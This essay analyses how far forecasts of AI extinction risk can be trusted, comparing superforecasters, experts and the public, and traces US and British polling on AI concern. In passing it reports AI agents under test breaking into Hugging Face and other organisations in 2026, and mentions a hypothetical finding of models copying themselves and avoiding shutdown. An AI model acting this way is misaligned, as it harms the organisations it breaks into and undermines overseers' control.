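A forecaster who says "1 in 1,000" about many different events is well calibrated if about one in every thousand of them happens. Checking this takes a very long record. After 100 such forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 90% chance of having seen none of the events happen. If the events really have a 1% chance, ten times what the forecaster says, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none. It takes about 3,000 forecasts without a single event to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because

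0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even with 10,000 forecasts, luck alone could easily put the number of events anywhere from 4 to 17.

Asking more people doesn't help, because a thousand forecasts of the same event share one outcome. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) analyses 435,259 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, but these cover only 2,018 events. If each event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, we would expect about two to happen.

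Small flaws in the record also matter more when probabilities are small. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so yes answers are overrepresented among the questions that have closed so far. In the Metaculus data, 35 events had already happened although their deadlines had not passed. After allowing for the forecasts, including these events raised the share that happened by 1.47 percentage points. That makes little difference to a forecast of 50%, but it is nearly 15 times a probability of 0.1%.

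Larger records exist. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling forecasts on different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. Prediction markets are also prone to the favourite-longshot bias, in which bettors typically pay too much for unlikely outcomes. A record this large could show whether forecasts of "1 in 1,000" are accurate for everyday subjects, but the result might not apply to extinction.

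### Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

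| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models probably explains all four outcomes, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Any one of them favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of only two to four. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities each group gave them, which gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of about 65.

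The Olympiad result has the same bias as the early Metaculus events. The institute had asked what year AI would win gold, so the question could be answered in 2025 only if AI won early.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. They may have done better there because specialists tend to expect more progress in their own field, rather than because they understood AI better.

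Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of that gap may reflect effort, because the public answered a survey while the participants had months to research and discuss the questions.

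Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If it improved the public's forecasts by as much, the public's median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's own forecasts.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A good short-run score is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction, since a person who predicts every year that humanity will survive will be right every year until extinction happens.

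The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The study could have missed a weak link, because with about 169 people a correlation has to reach roughly 0.15 to be significant. Luck also has a large effect on scores based on 38 questions, which would make any real relationship look weaker. But the results don't support the idea that more accurate forecasters saw either less or more danger.

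### Other forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast scores on AI benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts were also too low at first but were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated from the start.

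Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that many forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to around 90% by the end of 2025. The result was closer to 80%.

Most questions from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, are still open, and unlike the tournament, it has no accuracy score for each group. The experts' forecast was too low on one early question, but only by about three test problems, which is weak evidence about anyone's forecasting ability. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report by the institute,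 says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two.

LEAP asked the public, experts and superforecasters to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, which METR's result of 8 May already exceeds, unless METR revises it downwards. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, so the superforecasters will have been closest if the year's best result is above about 3 hours and 27 minutes. That seems likely, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record roughly doubled from 1.5 hours within three weeks of the survey opening. But the three medians were within half an hour of each other, so the result will provide little evidence about which group to trust.

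### Experts or superforecasters?

AI experts know the technology, and they were less surprised by its progress. But people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying that danger, and may then find it harder to conclude that the danger is small. Researchers who build AI may have the opposite incentive. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run, where no result was likely to embarrass them, but not for the short run. People who expect the danger to come late would also answer this way, so the pattern isn't proof of bias.

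Superforecasters have forecast many kinds of events well. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But they earned the title by answering tightly defined questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that such questions lack the messiness of real problems, and that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers already interested in forecasting.

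Some AI systems now also have good short-run forecasting records. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, according to Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*. Few people would trust one of those systems' estimates of extinction risk because of its score alone, and we should be similarly careful with superforecasters' estimates.

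Superforecasters' errors about AI progress matter less for judging their extinction estimates than they might seem to. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two sides mostly disagree about what very capable AI would do and how soon it would do it, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either question.

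The collaboration also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and could settle the dispute. The answer to even the best one would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. For example, an independent evaluator might find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening.

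Another question with a 2030 deadline has a similar problem. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought it unlikely.

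Giving one group more weight than the other has a fairly small effect on a combined estimate. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds combines the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1.1%. Giving the experts twice as much weight as the superforecasters raises it to 1.5%.

### When a large crowd helps

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The middle guess was within 1% of the true weight, although many guesses were far off. The guesses were too high about as often as they were too low, so most of the errors cancelled.

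A crowd's average can be written as

average answer = truth + shared error + average individual error

Averaging more people's answers reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the error they share. If individual errors are independent and typically about 30 percentage points, averaging 2,400 answers reduces their effect to about 0.6 points.

People at the fair could see the ox, and many knew something about livestock. Members of the public who estimate the probability of extinction from AI have mostly seen the same films and news stories, and they answer the same question wording. In the tournament's public sample, the median estimates from two response formats differed by a factor of 600,000. At least one of those medians must contain an enormous shared error, which surveying a million people instead of 912 would not have removed.

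Adding people to a group can make its majority more likely to be wrong. Under the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that people vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Among 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Nobody knows whether members of the public are more likely to be right than wrong on a question such as "Is the risk above 1%?"

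Averaging can also miss information when people know different things. Suppose an event starts with a 10% chance, and two people each find a separate piece of evidence that halves its odds. Each will estimate about 5.3%, so their average will also be about 5.3%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate 2.7%. Analysts sometimes correct for this by moving the average further from 50%, which is called extremizing. The correction would be a mistake if everyone had relied on the same evidence, as many members of the public probably do for AI.

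Combining forecasts doesn't remove differences in skill. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives error scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters (lower is better). The forecasters were volunteers answering questions about ordinary events, so the general public would probably do worse on AI.

### Can these probabilities guide policy?

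Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these estimates. They say the estimates rest on personal judgement because there are no past cases of extinction from AI and no well-tested theory of it, and nobody can measure people's skill at judging events this rare. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so with something better than numbers that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

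The usual reply is that policymakers can't avoid using a probability. Karger argues that when members of Congress hold hearings on AI, they implicitly assume that the risk is large enough to matter. An official who rejects a safety measure as too expensive is also assuming that the risk is low, or that the measure wouldn't reduce it much. Stating the probability at least lets other people criticise it.

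A simple calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, then

value of the measure = probability × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion

| Estimate used | Value of the measure |
|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% | $24 trillion |
| Tournament's public sample, 2% | $16 trillion |
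| Superforecasters, 0.38% | $3 trillion |
| The same public sample, 1 in 30 million | $27 million |

A $100 billion measure is easily worth it on any of the first three estimates, so policymakers wouldn't need to choose between experts and superforecasters. The choice would matter for a $10 trillion measure, and a long worldwide halt to AI development might cost that much. The last row supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the same people's answers would justify spending either $16 trillion or $27 million.

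The calculation also assumes that the measure works. The figure of one tenth is as much a guess as the probability of extinction, and some measures could increase the risk, for instance by moving AI development to less careful companies or countries. Better estimates of the probability of extinction wouldn't resolve this uncertainty about the measure's effect.

Both sides can support measures that are cheap or useful for other reasons, but they disagree about expensive measures that make sense only if the risk is substantial. Refusing all of the expensive ones has the same practical effect as assuming that the risk is negligible, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports that assumption no more than it supports a high estimate. This reply shows that policymakers need an estimate, but it doesn't show that surveys provide a good one.

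*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of future biological catastrophes, but accepts that they may be wrong and that experts and superforecasters disagree substantially. Using the forecasts this way is reasonable if an analyst tries both groups' numbers and reports whether the conclusion changes.

### What each group's number can be used for

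For forecasts of AI capabilities over the next few years, experts deserve somewhat more weight than superforecasters, and the median of many forecasts deserves more weight than any one person's. For well-defined, near-term events in other fields, there is little reason to prefer either group, and the current trend is a good starting point.

The superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk, 0.4% and 3%, are best used together as a range for testing decisions. If a policy looks worthwhile at both figures, the disagreement isn't a reason to reject it, but if it looks worthwhile at only one, the surveys aren't enough to decide whether to adopt it. Neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish a 3% risk from a 1% risk, and the true risk could lie outside the range.

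The public's median estimate should hardly change anyone's view of how likely catastrophe is. It can show whether alarm is rising, if pollsters keep the question and response format the same. The public's views should count for much more on how much risk is acceptable and what society should give up to reduce it, because those questions are partly about values and people don't need to be good at forecasting to answer them.

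## Did public concern follow warnings from researchers and industry?

Public concern has not closely followed warnings from researchers and industry. YouGov has asked Americans almost the same question about AI ending the human race since April 2023, when 46% were concerned, compared with 45% in April 2026. Concern fell for more than a year after the best-known warning, the May 2023 statement on extinction, and had recovered before the warnings of September 2026. Experiments suggest that a warning can raise concern at least briefly, so researchers and companies probably have some influence.

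### Three claims about where the concern comes from

People who say that fear of AI extinction comes from elites can mean that companies promote the idea for their own benefit, that a funded network put it on the agenda, or that the public takes its opinion from prominent people. Any one of these could be true without the others.

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large firms were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Such fear could benefit large firms, since strict rules tend to cost small competitors more and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent signatories of the 2023 statement, replied on X and offered himself as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could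 speak freely about the existential threat."

The accusation has since focused on Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it of "gambling with our lives". But Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Coxon also claimed the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He had no obvious reason to defend Anthropic, so his claim is some evidence that the warnings are sincere, though a company can profit from a warning that it believes.

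The investor Marc Andreessen made the accusation about funding in a June 2023 essay that described AI risk researchers as "paid to be doomers". He invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest too. Some supporters of the network also credit it with changing public opinion. In November 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander included "Won the PR war" in a list of effective altruism's achievements, citing a poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with the 2023 statement. The funding is public. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, gave money to the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, and to the Forecasting Research Institute.

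Hinton's account of his change of mind suggests that progress in AI was another cause. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that this progress had changed his view that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". A funded network may still have helped people like him reach a larger audience.

Landymore claims that the public follows prominent people, writing that "by and large, the public is buying what AI leaders are saying." He cites Politico's September 2026 poll, in which only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. But the other 74% must include people with no view, and some people may believe the warnings because they already feared AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs had suggested a different cause in a discussion of a poll by The Argument from early that summer. He worried that the answer to what would make the public care more about AI is "a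 crisis."

Opinion polls can help test whether the public follows prominent people. They reveal little about who persuaded journalists and politicians to discuss extinction, and they can't show what motivates companies.

### What elite-cue theory predicts

An elite cue is a signal from a prominent person or institution that people use to form an opinion. The best-known theory of how this works is from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argues that most people don't carry around finished opinions. They pick up arguments from politicians, experts and journalists, reject some that clash with their values, and answer a pollster using whichever remaining arguments come to mind. A message changes someone's opinion only if they both receive it and accept it:

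P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that they receive it)

People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing when a message comes from the other side. The invented numbers below show how these two differences affect who changes their mind.

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if it has no party label | Change their mind | Accept it if it comes from the other party | Change their mind |
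|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 50% | 45% | 10% | 9% |

When elites agree, the opinions of the most attentive people in both parties should shift the most, and in the same direction. When elites divide by party, the opinions of attentive Democrats and Republicans should move apart, while those of inattentive people should hardly change.

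The closest measured parallel is climate change, another long-term threat that most people learn about mainly from other people. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010 and compared it with possible causes. Cues from politicians, such as statements and votes in Congress, had among the largest effects, as did the state of the economy. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely reflected those two factors. New scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had no effect on overall opinion.

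Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that Democratic politicians' messages about climate change were more common in the news than Republicans', and that scepticism among Republican voters grew after the Democratic messages. A message can therefore push people away from the view it supports.

If public concern about AI behaves like concern about climate change, warnings from researchers alone should have little effect on it, and party politicians should have more. Dramatic events should also have little effect, but the comparison is weaker here because people are used to storms and had no experience of AI systems breaking into companies. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 may be a better comparison, since American support for building nuclear plants fell after it.

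### Concern before 2023

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. The best series on extinction that starts before 2023 is British. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that in 2016, 5% of Britons included robots or AI among up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the May 2023 statement.

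The increase from 7% to 17% is consistent with the statement having frightened people, and no other cause of extinction on YouGov's list was chosen more often over those 15 months. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in that period, and nobody asked the question between their release and the statement. Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect human extinction in their lifetime, so they may have come to see AI as a more likely cause without becoming more worried about extinction overall.

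Another question in the series suggests that concern started rising much earlier. In 2023, 64% wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. This was 20 points more than in 2022 and 37 more than in 2016, which implies the share rose from about 27% to 44% before ChatGPT existed. However, the pandemic may have made people keener on planning for any disaster.

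Many Americans also told pollsters they were worried before the 2023 statement. In Monmouth University polls, 44% in 2015 and 55% in January 2023 were worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence. In a 2018 survey for GovAI, 12% expected very advanced AI to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. The 2015 and 2018 answers predate both ChatGPT and the statement, but Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's 2014 warnings about AI could explain them, as could decades of films about killer robots.

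Monmouth's 11-point rise came before the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and before Hinton left Google. It came after ChatGPT's release, so people may have been reacting to a product that they or their friends had tried.

### The same question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults about AI ending the human race on 3 April 2023, and YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November. MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, reports the late 2024 result. The 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the latest come from YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adult citizens. From late 2024, the polls also measured how many people expected AI to affect society negatively.

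| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | not available |
| November 2023 | 43% | not available |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Concern was three points lower in November 2023 than in April, which suggests that the May 2023 statement did not cause a large, lasting increase. Concern was lower even though Britain had hosted a widely reported summit on AI safety that November. It then fell another seven points in about a year, although prominent researchers continued to speak out. Hinton, for example, used the attention from his Nobel Prize in October 2024 to repeat his warning.

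The statement could still have had a short effect that faded before November, or prevented a larger fall. Testing this would require monthly counts of how often people saw such warnings, like the records of statements and coverage that Brulle and colleagues compared with concern about the climate.

The nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is too large to be due to sampling error. Each of these small polls has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for the difference between them is between five and six points. The events and warnings of summer 2026 can't have caused the rise either, because they came later.

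One possible explanation is that people became more negative about AI in general over the same period, as the last column of the table shows. In June 2025, YouGov found that 50% of respondents had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, up from 43% in March. More respondents were also very concerned about deepfakes and about becoming dependent on technology. Warnings about extinction wouldn't directly cause most of these changes, so it seems more likely that people's overall view of AI worsened and they answered every question about it more negatively.

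The first figure in the series is less reliable than its large sample suggests. YouGov explained at the time that the extinction question came third in a short poll in April 2023. Another question in that poll asked about the six-month pause that more than 1,000 technology figures had just called for. In 2026, the extinction question came after questions on many other subjects. If the pause question had raised the 2023 figure by five points, concern would really have risen modestly over the three years instead of staying the same.

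British polling also shows little sign of a steady rise in concern after 2023. In a later YouGov survey of several Western countries, 9% to 16% of people in each country chose robots or AI as a top-three cause of extinction, compared with 17% in Britain in 2023. LEAP's public sample hardly changed its expectations of AI's power between 2025 and 2026.

### Did voters follow their parties?

Overall figures can hide large changes that cancel out. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. This question is much broader than one about extinction, but its answers by party go back further. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these shares of people who were more concerned than excited.

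| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Zaller's theory predicts that both parties will move together when a message has no party label, and the warnings of 2023 came mostly from scientists and executives. But ChatGPT became available to Republicans and Democrats at the same time, so shared experience with it would produce the same pattern.

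Democrats and Republicans also differed little on extinction in 2023. That August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Clearer Thinking, a research group, also found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. All the demographic traits it studied together explained only 8% of the differences in concern.

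After 2023 the parties moved in opposite directions on Pew's question. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Strong liberals and conservatives usually follow politics more closely than moderates, so this looks much like what Zaller would expect once a subject becomes partisan.

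The timing suggests that politicians influenced public concern more than AI researchers did. Researchers were warning everyone, but only Democrats became more concerned. President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has strongly supported AI development, and Republican voters may have followed him. Democrats may also have become more concerned about AI because he supported it, as Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change would suggest.

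The shift in which party is more concerned about AI may also reflect general pessimism, since people tend to be gloomier about the country's future when the other party holds the White House. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats overtook them after Donald Trump returned. Pew's data can't separate this effect from a response to what politicians said about AI.

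According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are a little over a quarter of adults and nobody else changed, the increase among liberals would add about five points to the national figure. Conservatives seem to have become more comfortable with AI in daily life but no less afraid that it will end humanity.

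The party gap also predated the events of summer 2026. Pew carried out its latest survey in June. A few months earlier, YouGov had found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about some technology, not necessarily AI, ending the human race.

### Events and warnings in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation METR published on 26 August. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Coxon resigned early in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to coordinate on slowing AI development. Altman and Musk supported him.

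Public First started interviewing people for Politico the next day. Its results, and Quinnipiac's later in the month, showed widespread fear about human survival, but neither poll shows how much of that fear was new. Large majorities had also expressed concern in earlier polls. In December, before the 2026 warnings, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

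Even a clear rise in concern between June and late September would be hard to attribute to one cause. Someone interviewed in mid-September could have heard about the break-ins, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, or all three. The break-ins probably also helped cause the warnings and gave people a reason to believe them, so people frightened by the warnings would also have been reacting partly to the break-ins.

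Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence that month and Trump rejected the idea, The Blaze reports. Politico's poll found a modest gap between the parties' voters, smaller than a simple party split would predict. About 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with about 60% of Trump's voters, and 17% of each group called the risk almost certain. CBS News also found that month that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship.

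One reason may be that politicians weren't neatly divided by party. Sanders appeared at a Washington forum on AI alongside Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser, according to Common Dreams. Republicans would have heard opposite messages from Bannon and Trump.

The partisan gap was wider when the question didn't mention extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". Whether voters seem to follow their parties therefore depends on which question is asked.

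The effects of events and warnings would be easier to separate if a pollster had interviewed the same people in June, in August after the break-ins became public, and again after Amodei's essay. Researchers could also run an experiment in which some people read about the break-ins, some read Amodei's warning, some read both and some read neither. But many participants would already know about both, so the experiment would underestimate the effects.

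### What people hear, and whether it changes their minds

News coverage of AI has long relied on companies. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of British news about AI and found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources had ties to industry, almost twice as many as came from universities. This supports the view that companies shape what people read about AI, but not the view that they spread fear of extinction, since most product announcements are positive.

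Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of New York Times articles and found that coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of it had grown in the years before 2016. The study is too old to show how newspapers covered the warnings of 2023 and 2026.

Heavy coverage doesn't always change what people think about. During the AI summit of November 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, compared with 17% around the time of the May statement. Both times, about half thought first of everyday effects such as jobs.

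People who know more about AI may be more worried. In the late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. This fits Zaller's prediction that a message without a party label affects attentive people most. But worry may lead people to read more about AI, and some people who claim to know a lot do not. Working in technology seems to make little difference. When YouGov asked in 2026 about any technology ending humanity, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults.

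The most direct survey evidence that warnings influenced the public comes from Britain. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same. Priya Minhas of Opinium concluded that the conversation about risk was "cutting through".

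These answers show that many people knew about the warnings, but are weaker evidence that the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. People are often wrong about why they do things, and someone who had already lost interest in chatbots might give a more serious reason. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after the warnings would be stronger evidence. None of these polls asked people where they had first heard that AI might cause extinction.

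Experiments can measure the effect of warnings without asking people to explain their own concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as discrimination and false information. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

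Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, we can be confident that reading them caused the difference. The result supports the claim that messages can influence public concern, and counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. But participants answered soon after reading. According to Zaller's theory, recent messages have the most influence on survey answers, so the effect could disappear within days. In real life, people also see competing headlines or skip articles about AI entirely.

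### The Harvard book event

The audience survey at Harvard University measured the effect of a much longer message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

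*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which it gives as 70%. But most people gave the same answer twice. Of the 35 who changed bands, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The effect was largest for people who had heard little about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
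|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Zaller's account. Everyone in the room received the message, so the differences come from how readily people accepted it, and newcomers had fewer counterarguments. The expert row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their answers, so it is weak evidence that experts found Soares unconvincing.

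The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk and no follow-up weeks later. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously.

The more basic problem is that people chose to attend. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 undergraduates at Harvard, which hosted the event, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The audience might therefore have reacted differently to Soares than Harvard students in general would have.

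Even a large effect on an audience like this may barely change the national average. If 1% of American adults attended a similar event and each raised their estimate by 12 points, as the newcomers did, the national average would rise by 0.12 points. Most people come across warnings about AI as headlines or short clips. At Harvard, the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, but such people are probably the least likely to spend an evening hearing about it.

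## What can a match or a gap show about elite influence?

A match or a gap between the public's estimates and the experts' is only weak evidence about whether the public copied the experts, because either could easily arise whether or not people had listened to them. Comparing groups within the public, for example by party or by respect for science, is more informative. The most useful question would be what people think experts believe, but no published survey seems to have asked it about extinction.

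### Four inferences

When public and expert estimates are close, some readers conclude that the public has absorbed expert opinion, and others that the public has reached the same view independently. A higher public estimate looks like alarmism, while a lower one makes fear of extinction look like the concern of a small elite.

All four depend on which experts one picks. Rethink Priorities compared its 15% median with 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, more than 90% from the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 5% to 10% from surveyed AI researchers. It concluded that the public was not obviously out of step, but that this depended on the reference group. Experts' estimates range from effectively zero to 99%, so any public estimate will match some expert's.

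Researchers and the public can agree independently only if they used different evidence, but they have seen many of the same films and news stories. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, although the script had brought up Hollywood. Surveys can also push both groups in the same direction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in Scientific American that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea. If so, similar questions could do the same to the public.

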